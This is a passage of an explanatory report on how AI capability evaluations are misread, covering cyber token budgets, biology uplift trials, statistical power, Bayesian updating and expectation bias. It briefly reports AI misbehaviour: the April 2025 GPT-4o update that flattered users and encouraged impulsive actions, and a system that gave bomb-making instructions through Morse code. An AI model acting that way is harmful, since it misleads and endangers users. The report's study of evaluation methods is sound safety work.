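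AISI's longest-running comparison uses shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. AISI fixes the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple agent, so larger budgets can't explain the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

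The fixed budget makes the models comparable, but it also lowers their scores. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time within the budget, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the budget. Without the budget, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the best models could handle.

Researchers can partly separate the two causes by plotting each model's performance against its computing budget. Each curve shows what extra computing adds, and the gap between two curves at the same budget shows the difference between the models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did this for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the budget, with no sign of levelling off.

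But the separation is never complete, because using a large token budget well is itself an ability. AISI says it can't precisely divide the gains between the model and the software around it. The curves also don't establish how much ability the oldest models had, because AISI gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, a tenth of what the newest models got. However, the older models it studied usually gained less from extra tokens.

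Token budgets still matter for the strongest models. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so at least 6 of its 12 successful runs used at least that many tokens. AISI's limit for its harder capture-the-flag tasks was 50 million. Under that limit, AISI would have recorded a success rate of at most 50% on Zero Energy instead of 100%, unless the model had adapted by using fewer tokens.

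## Biology studies: null results read as no added risk

AISI's cyber ranges test what a model can do alone, but a language model can't do physical lab work, so researchers who worry about biological weapons usually test how much it helps a person who can. In January 2024, two studies compared people with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference. The results were first taken to mean that language models added little or no risk. Within 18 months, two leading developers had released models under stronger biological safeguards, although neither had proof that its model was dangerous.

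### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares two groups of people who do the same tasks. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can also use a model. The organisers assign people at random, so neither group is likely to start with more ability, and the graders don't know who had the model.

Studies measure uplift against the control group's results, which internet access can raise. During its own trial, OpenAI learned that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected.

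The tasks range from answering test questions to weeks of laboratory work, so two "uplift" figures may measure different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates.

### The RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024

The first study came from RAND, a US policy research organisation. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported on 15 three-person teams playing attackers. Each team planned one of four attacks. All the teams could use the internet, and for each attack one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one.

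According to the certification company AI CERTs, the teams had up to 80 hours, and judges rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's p-value as 0.64. If using a model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such studies.

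RAND concluded in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes a stronger conclusion published with the report, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. He thought this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only planning. The stronger conclusion is also a claim about the risk itself, whereas the abstract describes only what the study could measure.

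*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial by OpenAI, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The participants did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

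GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though the model's tendency to write long answers may explain some of that. The model didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. In the discussion section, however, OpenAI interpreted the results to mean that the model may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. The experts' larger gain may also not be due to their expertise, because they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

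### What 25 people per group can detect

In February 2024, the critic Gary Marcus published a commentary whose headline called OpenAI's study "deeply worrisome". The main reason for worry is statistical. A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. When power is low, a null result is likely whether or not the model helps.

OpenAI compared 25 experts who had GPT-4 with 25 who did not. Suppose that individual scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the model truly adds 1 point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or 0.57 points. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, the observed gap must exceed about 0.95 points to be significant. The true gain is barely above that, so the trial would detect it only about 54% of the time.

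OpenAI's threshold was much stricter because it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to prevent false alarms. Without it, a researcher who runs 50 tests at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms even if there are no real effects. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. To be significant, the observed gap would then have to exceed about 1.85 points, nearly twice the true gain.

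| True gain from the model, in points | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant result, 5% threshold | 22% | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| Chance of a significant result, 0.1% threshold | 1% | 8% | 28% | 61% |

The trial would have needed about 125 people per group, five times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain at the strict threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects with its sample. It had kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned about the subject.

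The correction suits a researcher who wants to know which of the 50 differences are real. To find out whether GPT-4 helped at all, a single test of total accuracy would be more natural, and OpenAI reports in a footnote that this difference would have been significant. That doesn't prove an effect, because researchers who choose a test after seeing the data can pick one that gives a significant result. But it makes "no uplift" a poor summary of the trial. OpenAI also warned that standard methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas a false negative may be much worse in tests for dangerous capabilities.

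RAND's study had even less power because it compared teams, and there were only 15. Even if they had been split eight against seven, the averages would have had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. A forum post about the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of...*, quotes the researchers as cautioning that the results could depend on who was in each team, and as wanting more sensitive tests with more models and more researchers.

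### Stronger safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Under Anthropic's policy, a model gets these protections if it reaches a danger threshold, or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below one.

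Part of the evidence came from a new trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. The plans were still flawed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that in separate tests by experts, Anthropic found that both of its new models made mistakes serious enough to stop many attackers from succeeding.

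Anthropic called its trial an important update to RAND's null result, but the comparison doesn't show that RAND had missed an effect. RAND had tested models from the summer of 2023, while Anthropic used newer ones, with different people and less time. RAND's result could have been correct for the models it tested and out of date by 2025. Anthropic's groups were also small, so a large effect could be partly luck.

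The other main piece of evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and virologists. Its 279 questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the test taker must pick every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. A random guess would succeed about once in 16 tries with a list of 4, and about once in 1,000 with a list of 10. Experts average only 22% on questions in their own specialities, even though they can look things up.

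In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test. Anthropic reports that its models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most other public multiple-choice biology tests had already become too easy to tell the best models apart.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company would treat the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company did not think it acceptable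 to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

Both the evidence and the burden of proof had therefore changed since January 2024, when a trial that failed to demonstrate uplift was widely taken as reassuring. By mid-2025, both companies were applying safeguards because they couldn't rule uplift out. By that standard, a null result from a trial as small as RAND's offers little reassurance, since it can't exclude a large effect.

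### A milestone that experts expected after 2030

Specialists outside the companies had also underestimated how fast models would improve on the virology test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records about when AI would reach various milestones. Most didn't expect AI to beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, at least five years ahead of the typical forecast. Another milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably also been met.

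The same experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, this implies that the risk had already increased fivefold. But people who expect a milestone after 2030 may imagine it in a world where models are also far more capable in every other way. When the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, with a slightly different definition of the outbreak, the median forecast was again 0.3%.

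### Large gains on a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested uplift with far more data than the 2024 studies and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little biology experience. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models at once, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

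Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, about 3.5 times as high. According to the abstract, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Its 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

| Average score | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
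|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not listed here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

One of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design task, gave a null result. People with models averaged 53.4% and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All participants had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, so a model's ability to find the right source gave little advantage. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

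Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, they scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices with models. Zhang and colleagues think the participants were not getting the most out of the models, which makes this partly an elicitation gap. The trial is also weaker than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because just 10 people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models.

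A planning trial by Amazon researchers and outside specialists was less clear-cut. Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant scientific education and had experts grade their attack plans without knowing who had used a model. They separately assessed help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. Some model-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert's instructions would be, but the study confirmed a statistically significant uplift that was large enough to matter only for radiological weapons, so the biology result was again null.

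### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Plans and test answers don't show whether someone can do the work by hand. Anthropic tried to test this in 2024 with a pilot study of eight people doing basic laboratory procedures. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic instead concluded that hands-on know-how might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

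Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, then ran a much larger trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to the internet alone or to the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

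The main measure, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%; p = 0.759). If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were much harder than they expected, so the trial was underpowered even with three times as many people as Anthropic's and RAND's combined. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The tasks in Anthropic's pilot had instead been too easy to reveal uplift.

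People with models did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of people without models (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that estimates the effect on a typical task. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it's weaker evidence than the main test would have been. Still, it's more informative than "no significant difference", because it suggests that a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a tripling of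 success on a typical task is unlikely.

This time the experts had expected too much from the models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
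| Forecasters with strong track records | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, and nine raised it.

### Test scores and practical help

One view is that people read too little into the early studies and still underestimate the risk. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that widely available models can help anyone working with viruses, including people who intend harm, overcome practical problems. It also objects that some companies set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist might not reach them. OpenAI's 2024 data fit the claim about the early studies, since the experts in that study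 gained more than the students and most of the later evidence comes from novices.

The opposing view is that test scores overstate practical help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing research was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The Active Site trial gives this view better support than it had in 2024. Participants with models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. For one of the tasks, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice is unlikely to notice. The benchmark questions, by contrast, come from experts who already know what to ask.

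The trial may also understate what models can do for a more skilled user. About 40% of the people given models never uploaded an image, and training in using them lasted only four hours. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone wouldn't have been enough to change the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since an attacker could have better tools and more experience.

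The two sets of results are compatible because a model can make a novice much better at answering questions about an experiment and only slightly better at carrying it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, and for users of different skill levels. A state laboratory is already capable, so it may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a lone novice.

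The January 2024 trials covered only the first of these abilities, finding information and planning with it, so their null results couldn't support a conclusion about the rest. The 2026 laboratory result will go out of date, because its participants used models from mid-2025. After seeing that result, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

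## How prior expectations delay recognition

Replies to Apple's puzzle paper came within weeks, while the reassuring interpretation of the biology trials lasted more than a year. The table compares all seven cases. Each interval runs from the first interpretation to the first well-documented revision, though some revisions later needed correction.

| Case | First reading | Revised reading | Time between | Error in the first reading | What exposed it |
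|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | The late jump in accuracy is luck (January 2022) | The general rule forms gradually before the jump (2023) | About 1 year | Understated | Working out how the network computes its answers |
| Emergent abilities | Abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale (2022) | The metric creates some of the jumps (2023) | About 1 year | Overstated | Rescoring the same answers |
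| SWE-bench Verified | A higher score means better real software work (August 2024) | Leaked fixes and faulty tests distort the scores (February 2026) | 18 months | Overstated | Auditing the tasks and questioning models about the fixes |
| Random rewards | Random rewards bring out strong reasoning (June 2025) | A low baseline and memorised questions explain much of the gain (by February 2026) | Up to 8 months | Overstated | Better baselines and half-finished questions |
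| Puzzle tests | Models can't reason past a certain complexity (June 2025) | Models often know a method but slip or give up (from June 2025) | Under 1 month | Understated | Asking for a program instead of a list of moves |
| Cyber evaluations | Models are unlikely to change attack or defence (April 2024) | The test setup hid much of their ability (June 2024) | 2 months | Understated | Tools, room to reason and repeated attempts |
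| Biology studies | Models add little or no risk (January 2024) | Developers can't rule out substantial help (May 2025) | 16 months | Understated | Power calculations, a newer trial and a virology test |

Corrections came fastest where outsiders could easily rerun the tests. Anyone with access to the models could try Apple's puzzles, and Project Zero could rerun Meta's cyber tests with its own software. The SWE-bench audit needed teams of engineers, and the biology question needed new trials with human participants. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the delays, though, because GPT-3's arithmetic was easy to rescore and the correction still took about a year.

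Some corrections are also stronger evidence of an original mistake than others. Project Zero tested existing models, so Meta's scores were misleading from the start, while RAND may have been right about the older models it tested.

The list can't show which kind of error is more common, because it leaves out misreadings that nobody has corrected. It also makes corrections look quicker than they are, since a mistake from 2025 that takes five years to correct can't be in it yet. The balance between overstated and understated readings is unreliable too, because an overstated reading can go uncorrected as long as scores keep rising, while an understated one is disproved as soon as someone gets the model to succeed.

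### How much one result should change a belief

Some delay is reasonable. A researcher with good reason to think an ability unlikely should want more than one odd result before she changes her mind. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change her view, by multiplying her initial odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't.

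Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. Her test detects the ability 30% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 50 have the ability, and the test misses it in 35 of them. The other 50 lack it and also produce null results. So 35 of the 85 null results, or 41%, come from models that have the ability. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, it misses only 5 of the 50, and the share falls to 5 out of 55, or 9%.

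Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and her test doesn't find it. If she believes the test detects the capability 90% of the time, when it really does so 30% of the time, she will lower her estimate to 9% when it should be 41%. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption about her test. Repeating the test would help only if each run had an independent chance of success, and even then she would need seven null results to match one from a test that detects 90% of cases. If the model fails because it has no debugger, every run will fail for the same reason.

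The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. An evaluator who initially thought the model equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200 should now assign the higher rate a probability of only 7%. If the two candidate rates were instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability of the higher one should fall only to 44%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Even these figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent.

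Surprising results, by contrast, raise the probability that the ability exists. The next table is based on the assumptions that each anomaly is five times as likely if the ability exists as if it doesn't, and that the anomalies are independent.

| Starting belief | After one anomaly | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% | 97% |

Someone who starts at 20% passes 50% after one anomaly, while someone who starts at 2% needs three. Both are rational. The sceptic goes wrong if she explains away each anomaly separately and returns to 2% every time, because she will never get above 9%, however many she sees. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by counting three odd results from one faulty test as three pieces of evidence.

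### How expectations get into results

Physics has a longer record of such delays than AI research, and later measurements have often settled what the right answer was. In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng describes how Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, in 1915. Their model predicted 1, and they got 1.02, give or take 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American scientist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

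Nobody knows exactly how this happened, but Jeng reports a suggestion by the historian Peter Galison that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that raised their value and left the ones that lowered it. An experimenter who expects a value of 1 will look for a fault if she measures 1.5, but will stop looking once she gets 1.02.

Grokking went unnoticed for a similar reason. Developers normally stopped a training run as soon as they saw the expected signs of overfitting. In the SWE-bench case, OpenAI checked unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. It suspected in 2024 that the benchmark understated its models' abilities, and it looked mainly for tests that rejected correct work.

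A 1978 review by Rosenthal, cited by Jeng, offers more direct evidence of uneven checking than the g-factor story. It covered 21 psychology studies, which compared what observers wrote down with mechanical recordings of the same responses. In about 140,000 observations, roughly two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis, compared with the half expected without bias.

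In another of Jeng's examples, Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small metal spheres and found values very close to a third of an electron's charge, as expected from free quarks. The group then redid the calculations with a random number added to the data, so that nobody could tell until the end whether a result was welcome. The new values were 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory.

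Researchers can also agree for bad reasons. According to *Not Normal* (2016), physics measurements are more likely to agree when they are published around the same time. This could come from shared expectations or just shared methods. AI researchers who use the same default prompt and scoring script can repeat one another's mistakes without expecting a particular result.

The biology trials show how researchers can mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of ability, since 15 teams were enough to detect only a very large effect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that reliably provided bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and no number of tests in plain English would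 have revealed it.

Headlines can spread faster than corrections, as they did when Stanford's news article turned a paper about metrics into a forecast about AGI. Exaggeration for effect may be partly responsible, but so is memory. *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Brewer and Lambert, 1993) describes research on the many published errors in citing a well-known study of chess players' memory. Most of the errors brought the study's findings closer to what people would expect. Undergraduates who read the original accounts and then recalled them made almost all the same mistakes. A qualification that doesn't fit what people expect is therefore easy to lose, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

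### Red spades and black hearts

In the best-known laboratory demonstration of people missing what they don't expect, Bruner and Postman (1949, *On the Perception of Incongruity*) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared first for 10 milliseconds and then for longer each time, up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

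On average, the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. All but one mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw in-between colours, such as purple or brown, on the red trick cards. The students had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but even at a full second they had recognised only 89.7% of the trick cards.

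Students recognised trick cards much faster if they had already seen others. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had seen only normal cards before it. After one trick card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84. Seeing normal cards first didn't help, so practice with the equipment can't be the main reason for the improvement.

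The exact sizes are less certain. No student saw more than four trick cards, so these four figures would give an overall average of at least 190 milliseconds, not 114. Bruner and Postman must have calculated the two sets of figures differently. Their explanation, that people resist seeing what they don't expect, is also open to question. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes them as calling their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

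The experiment applies only partly to research. After reviewing later work in psychology, Brewer and Lambert concluded that expectations strongly affect what people see only when the image is faint or ambiguous. A researcher can clearly see a score of 0.05 on her screen. But Brewer and Lambert also found that expectations can override clear evidence when people interpret or remember it, and the seven cases are mostly errors of interpretation.

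Expectations can also help people notice surprising behaviour. People look longer at something that doesn't belong in a scene, such as an octopus in a farmyard. Grokking caught researchers' attention because it broke a familiar rule about overfitting, and someone who didn't know that rule might have found it unremarkable.

Experience seems to have a similar effect in AI testing. In 2024, Meta took near-zero cyber scores at face value. After several years in which testers had failed to elicit models' full abilities, AISI attached a warning to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure.

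### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers' expectations about their tests can also lead them to trust a good score over a warning they can't measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains how it missed the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

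Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it.

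The company launched the new version because its metrics were good, even though testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong. By Sunday 27 April it could see there was a problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had noticed something its metrics missed.

The A/B test was weak evidence about whether the update had made the model sycophantic. One change in the update was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to please users will probably do well in a test of whether users are pleased, even if it has only become more flattering. A good result was therefore about as likely from a more flattering model as from a more helpful one, so it should have had little effect on beliefs about sycophancy.

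The testers' unease was better evidence, but how much better depends on how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI does not report. Hindsight also makes a vague hint look clearer than it was.

OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, much faster than in any of the seven cases, because people were talking to the model and could see how it behaved. Ordinary use is less likely to reveal a dangerous capability, since few users try to break into a company network or grow a virus.

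### Whether experts underestimate AI progress

If experts generally expect too little of AI, researchers should correct for this when they interpret a weak result. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 suggest that they did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters expected the best score on the MMLU exam questions to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Forecasters again guessed too low in his follow-up contest for 2023, and experts in the field were even further off.

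A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with what happened. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

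The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The typical superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical specialist predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Later forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media account about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

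| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
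| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where many of them expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. That expectation, rather than a misjudgment of the models' ability, may explain part of the error.

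The SWE-bench forecast shows how a faulty test can distort a forecasting record. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had lowered scores, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit then found an error rate high enough to make the predicted score of 88% unattainable if the faulty tasks were impossible to solve. Mythos Preview's later score suggests that many of them could be solved.

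Experts have been raising their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts predicted the longest software task that any model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. By early May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which was most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

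Experts have underestimated models' benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, particularly before 2025. This is a reason to start with higher expectations when a model fails a new test, but not to assume that every ability will soon be useful in practice. In the Active Site laboratory trial, for instance, specialists expected models to help participants far more than they did.

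### A model of detection lag

The delay also depends on which levels of danger evaluators test for. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long evaluators take to notice that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold. The model puts all dangerous capabilities on one scale, from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples, and the true level rises by one point per time step. Evaluators have tests for different levels on this scale. A test for a level above the true one always fails, while a test for a lower level may succeed or fail. The evaluators take the highest level at which a test succeeds as their estimate, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

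The quality of testing at each level is a rate. If that rate is a constant k, the chance that evaluators have noticed the true level y crossing the threshold y\* is 1 − exp(−k(y − y\*)). Their estimate eventually settles, on average, about 1/k points below the true level.

The table shows four scenarios with the threshold at 5. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report for strong and weak testing. In two of the scenarios, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had paid for tests of more serious dangers.

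| Testing | Chance of noticing by level 6 | Average delay, if evaluators notice | Chance of still missing it at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 86% | 0.5 steps | Almost 0 |
| Weak at every level | 39% | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | 86% | Just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 39% | 1.27 steps | 41% |

The average delay looks better in the last row than in the second only because it excludes crossings that nobody notices. Evaluators do worst when they set the threshold above the level where good testing stops. Their chance of missing the crossing then rises above 80%, even if they test the lower levels well.

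Evaluators who expect dangerous abilities to be far off have little reason to build tests for them, so in Bova and colleagues' model their expectation can go uncorrected. They test the lower levels of ability carefully, find what they expected, and are very unlikely to notice that the true level has risen. Bova and colleagues add that competition between companies can have the same effect by leaving less time and money for new tests.

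Recognition can also be delayed after a test succeeds. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. Evaluators on a tight deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false positive, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Bova and colleagues explain that it is hard to work out the detection rate of any real set of tests, and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since a model can be strong at hacking and weak at biology.

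### The cost of false alarms

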